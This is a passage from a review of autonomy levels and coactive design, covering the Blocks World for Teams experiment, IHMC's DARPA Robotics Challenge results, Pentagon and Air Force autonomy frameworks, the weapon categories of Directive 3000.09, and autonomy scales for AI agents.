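The experiment by Johnson and colleagues used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and a software agent search nine rooms for colored blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order. The players cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The researchers predicted that making the agent more autonomous would help the team up to a point and then hurt it, because the agent would need less management but become harder to follow.

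The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology. Each played once with each of four versions of the agent:

| Version | Commands the person could give | Decisions the agent made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | None |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | None |
| 3 | Find a color, or deliver it | Which room to search |
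| 4 | Achieve the goal | All of them |

The agent never made a mistake, so people could not trust it too much. They also could not underuse it, because each version accepted only its own most advanced commands. The agent reported when it had finished a task, but not what it was carrying or which blocks it had seen.

The researchers ranked the four versions using Sheridan and Verplank's levels and a measure of how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. Needing levels to set up the test is slightly awkward for critics of levels, but these versions are easy to rank because each takes over more of the same job than the one before.

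Two of the predictions clearly came true. As the agent's autonomy increased, participants found it less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they were also less aware of what it was doing and would do next. The test statistics for the two sets of rankings were 34.2 and 49.7, both above the 7.8 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

The results for performance are weaker. Average completion times improved at first and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues pointed out that version 4 was not the fastest for 20 of the 24 participants (83%). This is weak evidence, because if all four versions were equally good, version 4 would not be the fastest 75% of the time, and a result of 20 or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of such experiments.

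Teams showed more signs of poor coordination with version 4. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often, and the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same color when the team needed only one. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five with version 4 and three with version 1, but that is too few to conclude much. The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, yet the team did about the same amount of work, so a machine's idle time is a poor measure of team performance.

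Participants mostly favored version 3. Fifteen thought it performed best, compared with four for version 4, and it was the version participants most wanted to play with again. One reason they gave was that it was "automatic, but still have control."

More autonomy did not clearly keep improving performance, but the experiment did not establish that it slowed the team either. In *RT4T* (2015), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described the same results as showing a turning point in completion time as well as in errors and rankings. This overstates the evidence on completion time, since they again reported that the differences in time were not significant.

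A more basic limitation is that all four agents worked silently. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out support for interdependence to see what would happen without it. They therefore showed some problems caused by neglecting interdependence, but did not test whether supporting it would solve them. An agent that announced "I have the red block" might have prevented much of the duplicated work in version 4.

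Johnson and colleagues also reported a second experiment, in which 12 people played in all-human teams of two to eight and could talk freely. Typically, about 60% of their communication consisted of updates on their progress or on where blocks were. These updates were not strictly necessary to finish the task, and their share rose when the order of the blocks created more interdependence. This is good evidence that people offer one another a lot of optional help, but not that the help made them faster, because the researchers did not report comparing talkative teams with quiet ones.

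### First, second and second

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a much harder test. Teams had to operate humanoid or similar robots remotely in imitation disaster zones. IHMC did well in all three rounds:

| Round | Maximum score | IHMC | Closest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual contest, 2013 | 60 | 1st, with 52 | Worcester Polytechnic Institute, 39; MIT, 34 |
| Trials, December 2013 | 32 | 2nd, with 20 | SCHAFT, 27; Tartan Rescue, 18 |
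| Finals, June 2015 | 8 | 2nd, with 8 in 50:26 | KAIST, 8 in 44:28; Tartan Rescue, 8 in 55:15 |

In the virtual contest, 26 teams controlled the same simulated robot. Each team made five attempts at each of three tasks: driving a car, walking over rough ground and connecting a hose. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the second-placed team's. But Johnson and colleagues credited their high score to the ability to recover when something went wrong.

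The Trials used real robots on eight tasks that DARPA (2013) built at a Florida speedway, including climbing a ladder, opening doors, cutting through a wall and closing valves. Each team had 30 minutes per task. The operators could not see the robot directly, and DARPA slowed their connection to it. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) reports that the link alternated between 1 megabit per second with a 0.1-second delay and 0.1 megabits per second with a 1-second delay. IHMC had decided from the start not to prepare for the driving task. It also scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practiced, so its 20 points apparently came from the other six tasks, which were worth 24 in total.

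In the Finals, teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day, once because of an operator's error and once because of a software bug, and the team scored seven. The team went more slowly on the second day and completed all eight. Only three teams had a perfect score in the final rankings (Lewis, 2015).

### How often the operator stepped in

The hose task in the virtual contest best shows how shared control worked. IHMC used adjustable recordings, or scripts, a method between full automation and controlling the robot joint by joint.

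Johnson and colleagues found that the team used 50 scripts in the five attempts, or ten per attempt, and that only half of them ran without intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's work and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time, and IHMC earned 19 of the 20 points for the task.

These counts suggest that full automation would have done badly. If each script had a 50% chance of working unaided, ten in a row would succeed about 0.1% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some interventions may have been unnecessary. If only the eight failures count, each script worked 84% of the time, and ten in a row would still succeed only about 17% of the time. Both estimates assume that failures are independent, and IHMC did not test them by running the contest task without an operator.

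Pure teleoperation would also have been difficult, but the team was glad to have it available. The operator used a virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and controlled the joints directly for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues believe they would have failed three of the five attempts without direct joint control. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed it.

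IHMC did not share control equally in every task, however, and some of its winning score came from ordinary remote control. The team ran out of time to finish its driving software, so the operator steered the car with the arrow keys. Driving was the team's weakest task, at 13 points out of 20, mainly because of trouble getting into the car and preparing to drive, but the last two attempts earned full marks.

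### Other reasons for IHMC's success

A contest ranks whole teams, and IHMC had strengths besides its design method, including extensive practice. IHMC described the virtual contest as partly "a sporting event" and let anyone on the team try out as an operator. Candidates had to earn full marks on a task many times, and do it again whenever the software changed. The team also built practice courses with steeper hills and thicker mud. For the Finals, it had a main operator, a co-pilot with a checklist of past mistakes, and two people planning strategy, and they practiced several times a day. A team that did all this with a more conventional interface might also have done well.

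Hardware also mattered after the virtual contest. According to Gizmag, KAIST's winning robot could kneel and roll on wheels, a considerable advantage in a contest where robots kept falling over, while IHMC's Atlas robot had to walk. The rankings could therefore understate the value of IHMC's method as easily as exaggerate it. The virtual contest is the better comparison because every team had the same robot, and IHMC won it by 13 points.

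The three results are also not independent. Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* reported that successful teams in the virtual contest received funding and an Atlas robot. DARPA then offered eight teams up to $1 million each after the Trials. Many of the same engineers worked on every round. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* noted that three of the top six teams finished in the same place in the Finals as in the Trials. IHMC could have come second twice because of a good method or a good team.

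The Robot Report's comparison of other teams' methods offers some support for sharing control. Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, used an approach similar to IHMC's and came third. NimbRo relied more on direct control by nine people and came fourth, with seven points in only 34 minutes. MIT, which also had an Atlas robot, gave it more autonomy and came sixth, with seven points in almost the same time IHMC took to score eight. A single point separated these four teams, so one fall could have changed the order.

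Tartan Rescue's success is also ambiguous evidence for coactive design. The team's leader, Tony Stentz, told MIT Technology Review that "the robot does what the robot's good at" and the human does the same. This is close to the 1951 Fitts list's advice, which coactive design was supposed to improve on. His account suggests that a team could do very well by dividing the work sensibly, perhaps without analyzing interdependence.

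*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) reports observations from the control rooms of 20 of the 23 teams. Teams tended to perform better when they balanced the abilities of the operator and the robot. This finding fits the idea behind coactive design and comes from researchers who did not invent it. But it is a correlation, and teams that were good at balancing these abilities were probably good at other things too, which may explain their performance.

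This evidence does not show that shared control beats full autonomy, because no leading team had a fully autonomous robot to compare. IHMC did not treat its division of work as permanent. It kept the robot's autonomy minimal in the virtual contest, added more for the Finals because of the time limit and the worse connection, and later said its ultimate goal was for the robot to do all the contest tasks autonomously.

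### Few independent tests

As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared machines designed using interdependence analysis with machines designed using a different method. The small trial with firefighters and researchers tested whether people could fill in a modified table, not whether it led to a better robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* credits coactive design with shaping IHMC's interface for the Finals and applies it to newer robots, but this is not a controlled test of the method. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) recommends the approach for AI agents but calls its implementation "a complex challenge".

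The most relevant recent experiment measures interdependence without testing the design method. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) studies teams of people and AI agents in Overcooked, a cooking game. It counts an interdependence when one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs. If player *j* acts first and player *i* acts later, the definition is:

add(a*ⱼ*) ⊆ pre(a*ᵢ*)

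An action's "add" is the facts it makes true, and its "pre" is the facts that must be true before it can happen. For example, one player puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The exchange counts as constructive only if the onion contributes to the goal and the players are not just passing it back and forth.

Earlier researchers had inferred from high scores that their agents were cooperative. *Who Is Helping Whom?* found that such agents often failed to get people to cooperate with them, and that a team's score did not necessarily match how much its members relied on each other. A high score therefore does not prove good teamwork. Teams may also be able to score well without good teamwork, in which case designers could waste effort supporting it. The paper's measure of reliance also misses much of the optional help that coactive design values, such as telling a partner that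 the soup is almost ready.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that joint work is better. It cites research in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combinations were more likely to help when people could judge how far to rely on the AI. Making a machine observable and predictable might help people judge this, but finding out would take a direct test.

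### What would settle it

An easy first step would be to repeat the blocks experiment, comparing versions 3 and 4 with and without agents that share information. If Johnson and colleagues are right, telling the person what the agent is carrying should help more in version 4, where the agent chooses the color itself, than in version 3. Other researchers have used the game to study which information teammates should share.

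Repeating the experiment would require many more people. Johnson and colleagues estimated that completion times varied by about 160 seconds between runs, while a typical mistake added about 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and runs vary independently, researchers would need about 450 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two versions. With 24 participants, they could reliably detect only differences of about 130 seconds or more. They would need fewer participants if each person played several rounds or if the block layouts were equally difficult. In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 94 people work with agents at three degrees of autonomy and registered their plan in advance. They studied whether people felt part of a team, but researchers testing performance could take the same precautions.

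Even a clear result would support only the principle that interdependence matters. To test the method, researchers would have to randomly assign designers to use it or an alternative. For example, 40 teams of engineers could each get the same simulated robot, task and deadline. Half would learn interdependence analysis, and the other half would spend equal time learning a good conventional method, such as choosing a level of automation for each stage of the work. New operators who did not know which method a team had used would then try the robots in normal conditions and after surprises such as a broken sensor or a blocked door.

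The researchers should compare success rates, completion times and recoveries from failure, and count the hours each team spent on design. They should also test the robot alone and under plain remote control, in case either does better than the shared version. Questionnaires could add the operators' point of view, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers scales based on the same theory of joint activity as coactive design. But operators may enjoy working with a robot that performs badly, so the ratings should not replace the other measures.

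Such an experiment would be expensive because each team produces only one design. Testing a robot with a hundred operators would give a more accurate score for that robot, but there would still be only 20 designs from each method.

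## Have defense organisations and AI developers given up levels?

The Pentagon had to decide what to do about levels without good evidence that the alternatives lead to better machines, because nobody has run an experiment to test this. After the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, the department's documents on autonomy mostly moved away from ranking whole vehicles on a single scale. Several still used levels for individual functions, however, and the department's rules for weapons rely on categories that work rather like levels.

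### A roadmap without numbered levels

The Autonomy Community of Interest is a Pentagon group that coordinates autonomy research across the armed services. Its leader presented the group's plans at an industry conference in March 2015 (Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). Bornstein began with the Board's 2012 report and repeated its advice to embrace the three-part framework of echelons, mission timelines and trade-offs, to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, and to develop new ways of testing it. Bornstein did not repeat the advice to abandon levels. The letters at the front of the Board's report had also left out that advice, so a busy official could easily have missed it.

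Bornstein's plan mostly did without levels. The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap had set dates for reaching levels, but Bornstein listed the capabilities to expect in the near, middle and far term. Machines would first get better at understanding speech and gestures, then at sharing authority with people, and eventually at recognizing what a commander intends. Engineers can test whether a robot obeys a spoken order without assigning it a level.

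Some use of levels remained. Bornstein wrote that neither people nor machines are truly autonomous, yet the testing plan goes from "semi-autonomous" hardware in the middle term to "a fully autonomous system" in the far term.

The rest of the plan did not follow the Board's framework either. Bornstein divided the research, which had a budget of $149 million for 2015, into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing. None of these matches any of the framework's three views. One goal, for people and machines to shift authority between them as the situation changes, does match what the Board wrote about missions.

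### The Board's second study

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) was mainly about trust and how the military could adopt autonomy faster. Its introduction sorts systems by kind instead of ranking them. Autonomy "at rest" works in software, as in a program that recommends cancer treatments, while autonomy "in motion" works in the physical world, as in a driverless truck.

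The Board also divided the underlying technology into sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming. For each, it listed what was already available, what was likely soon and what might take much longer. For example, machines could already plan routes, would probably soon avoid obstacles, and might eventually cope with crowded, fast-changing surroundings. Planners had wanted levels as a way to track progress, and these lists let them do that without assigning one number to a whole machine.

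The Board was less successful at ending arguments about definitions. In 2012 it counted simply automatic actions as autonomy. In 2016 it excluded systems that follow fixed rules, and required an autonomous system to choose among courses of action using its own understanding of the situation. Software that lands a drone by fixed rules would have counted as autonomy in 2012 but only as automation in 2016.

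The 2016 study also cites the IHMC researchers' article on the seven myths. The Board noted that no machine or person is truly autonomous, and said it would therefore sometimes refer to autonomous "capabilities" instead of "systems". The link is small because it concerns the article's point about wording, not its argument that autonomy has at least two dimensions.

### Scharre's three dimensions

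Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, proposed a more systematic alternative to a single scale in the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's 2015 NATO volume, *Autonomous Systems*. He cited the Board's rejection of levels and added that writers who propose levels rarely agree on what they are. He attributed the confusion to people using "autonomy" for three different things.

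One is the relationship between the person and the machine. A machine may stop and wait for a person ("in the loop"), act while a person watches and can intervene ("on the loop"), or act when nobody can intervene ("out of the loop"). Another is how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, from a simple mechanical response to behavior that it has taught itself. The last is the task. Each can change while the other two stay the same:

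| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Relationship | One missile-defense system waits for approval to fire, while another with the same software fires unless a person stops it |
| Sophistication | One thermostat is mechanical, another follows a program, and a third learns the household's habits |
| Task | A land mine and a toaster both use simple switches and need nobody once they are activated |

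The thermostats, the mine and the toaster are Scharre's examples. The last two show why Scharre considered it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A scale based on human involvement would put the mine and the toaster at the same level, although only the mine is dangerous.

Scharre described all three dimensions as spectra, but only the relationship between human and machine has clear steps. He acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. Tasks have no natural order, though some are riskier than others. The three steps of human control are still levels of autonomy, but they are used more carefully because they apply to one task at a time.

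Scharre's two dimensions also differ from the two that Bradshaw and colleagues proposed. Human control corresponds roughly to self-directedness, but sophistication is not the same as self-sufficiency. A mechanical thermostat is crude but can keep a room warm, while a robot that is teaching itself to walk is sophisticated but may keep falling over. Scharre's dimensions therefore leave out whether a machine can do its job, which people need to know when deciding how far to trust it.

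Even Scharre's own book still uses levels. A later chapter, by Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez, is titled "Choosing the Level of Autonomy". According to the book's preface, they argue that high levels are not necessarily desirable for many tasks and that the best solutions combine human and autonomous control.

### The Air Force keeps levels, then hesitates

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) kept levels. It came from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, who had earlier developed levels with Kaber. Endsley expected airmen and software to pass control of tasks, functions and even whole vehicles back and forth. Each function could be fully manual, have a decision aid, run under supervision or run with no human intervention. The airman would usually choose the level, considering the risk and whether anyone could verify what the software was doing. In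 a few cases, such as when lives were in immediate danger, the software might take over by itself.

Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* presents the idea as a grid, with functions such as guidance and targeting down the side and five levels across the top. A drone could have full autonomy for guidance but only a decision aid for targeting, and either level could change during the flight. The grid addresses the Board's objection that a machine can be at several levels at once, but it still uses levels.

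The second volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, four years later, came closer to the Board's position. Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) repeated the 2012 recommendation and agreed that it was hard to define levels that would help designers. They reviewed several newer definitions of autonomy, including one that the Autonomy Community of Interest had adopted from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Under that definition, autonomy depends on whether a system can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate. They chose not to add a formal definition of their own.

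Instead, they described how a good system should behave. People should be able to tell it what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, without having to explain how. Building on Scharre's dimensions, they called for three kinds of flexibility. A system with task flexibility can change jobs, for example from reconnaissance to jamming enemy signals. One with peer flexibility can act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. One with cognitive flexibility can solve a problem in more than one way.

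The F-16's automatic ground-collision system illustrates peer flexibility. The system is subordinate to the pilot until the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not respond to warnings. It then takes control, puts the jet on a safe path and becomes subordinate again when the pilot takes over. A single level for the whole flight could not describe this change, though a separate level for each phase could.

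Flexibility does not really replace levels, because it is a list of desirable qualities. More flexibility is not always better, although Zacharias and colleagues treated it as an improvement. A drone that can only photograph bridges may be cheaper and more predictable than one that can also choose other tasks.

Zacharias and colleagues returned to levels later in the same volume, where they included a modified version of the taxonomy that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. They also described an Air Force project in which one operator directs several unmanned vehicles using "control levels" that range from manual to fully autonomous. The operator can steer one vehicle by hand, specify every detail of a "play" (a task such as watching a building), or name only the play and location and let software choose the vehicle and route.

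In this project the levels are settings that an operator chooses during a mission. Operators need to tell a machine how much help they want, and a short ordered list is probably easier to use in a hurry than a discussion of trade-offs. This is a good reason to have levels in an interface, but not to use them to rank vehicles or measure technical progress.

The volume cites IHMC work by Johnson and colleagues that drew on the DARPA contest. It also recommends that designers provide observability and directability, two of coactive design's three requirements, but it cites Woods and Hollnagel for them. This recommendation is therefore not evidence that coactive design influenced the Air Force.

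### Categories for weapons

The Pentagon's most important classification of autonomy is in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, four months after the Board published its report, but the timing alone does not show that the report influenced it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can stop it.

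The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced its first version in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said the directive sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular one.

The directive's categories depend on a single function, choosing targets. The Israeli Harpy, which Williams and Scharre describe, circles over a wide area until it finds an enemy radar and then flies into it. It counts as an autonomous weapon, although it does only one narrow job. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is at most semi-autonomous if a person picks every target. This makes sense for a weapons policy, which is mostly about who decides to attack, though it would be an odd way to measure technology.

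Whether these categories count as levels depends partly on how the word is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes them as different levels of autonomy, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* treats them as categories of weapon. They are ordered by the person's role. In the first category a person has to choose the target, in the second a person only has to be able to stop the attack, and in the third a person may have no role. This order is much like the upper half of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it covers a single decision, as their scale was meant to.

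The Pentagon could hardly do without such a boundary. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, so program managers have to know which weapons qualify. They could not use the Board's framework to find out, because it does not score or sort systems. A US senator also uses the categories in a letter asking the Pentagon how it protects civilians in host nations from "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" (Gallego, 2026).

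The definitions are under review again. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending and recommended tighter definitions because people often confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

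CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants a bigger change. It argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, even if it runs far from the drone that attacks. Such software might pick 50 targets, and an officer might approve the whole list in a minute. The drones that carry out the strikes might then count as semi-autonomous because a person approved each target, even though the software did most of the choosing.

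### Calls for a new scale

Some defense analysts still want a scale of autonomy. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing on drones that team up with other aircraft, called for an Air Force framework that combines types of unmanned aircraft with levels of autonomy. It dismissed ALFUS for not specifically addressing aircraft. Besides ranking autonomy, the proposed framework would distinguish an aircraft's behavior from the automation that produces it and the underlying technology.

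The Mitchell Institute's reason was that people had no shared understanding of autonomy, which could confuse developers. The Board rejected levels because of almost the same complaint. Both could be right, because a scale that everyone accepted would reduce the confusion, but each new scale that only some people accept adds to it. The history of ALFUS suggests that a new scale is more likely to add to the confusion.

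The levels of autonomy in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) mostly describe where in an organization decisions take place, which is closer to the Board's echelons than to a ranking of machines. With "system level" autonomy, strategic leaders set policy and direction. With "delegated" autonomy, an autonomous process follows set rules when nobody gives it instructions. With "operational and tactical" autonomy, decision-makers closer to the action are free to act.

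### Levels for AI agents

Ordered scales are also common in recent work on AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. In 2025 Feng and colleagues defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A single scale works for them because they treat autonomy as separate from capability. They also suggested certificates stating an agent's level, which are easier to use with a short label.

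The Board's point about several levels at once also applies to agents. A programming agent might edit files while its user only observes, but ask for approval before spending money. Its developer could publish a level for each kind of action or one for the whole agent. A user who saw only "observer" might reasonably worry that the agent could spend money without approval. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* ranks an agent by its strongest independent action. That rank is useful to someone who wants to limit the damage an agent can do, but it gives little information about the agent's ordinary work.

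*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses several dimensions but still divides each one into levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, which also has several dimensions, treats role and authority separately and is less like a ranked scale.

The older critiques most clearly influenced the work on human-AI teams that draws on coactive design, rather than these rating schemes. Other similarities, such as separating what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do, are not evidence of influence. Computer security specialists have long restricted programs' permissions regardless of their capabilities, and could have reached the same distinction without reading robotics research.
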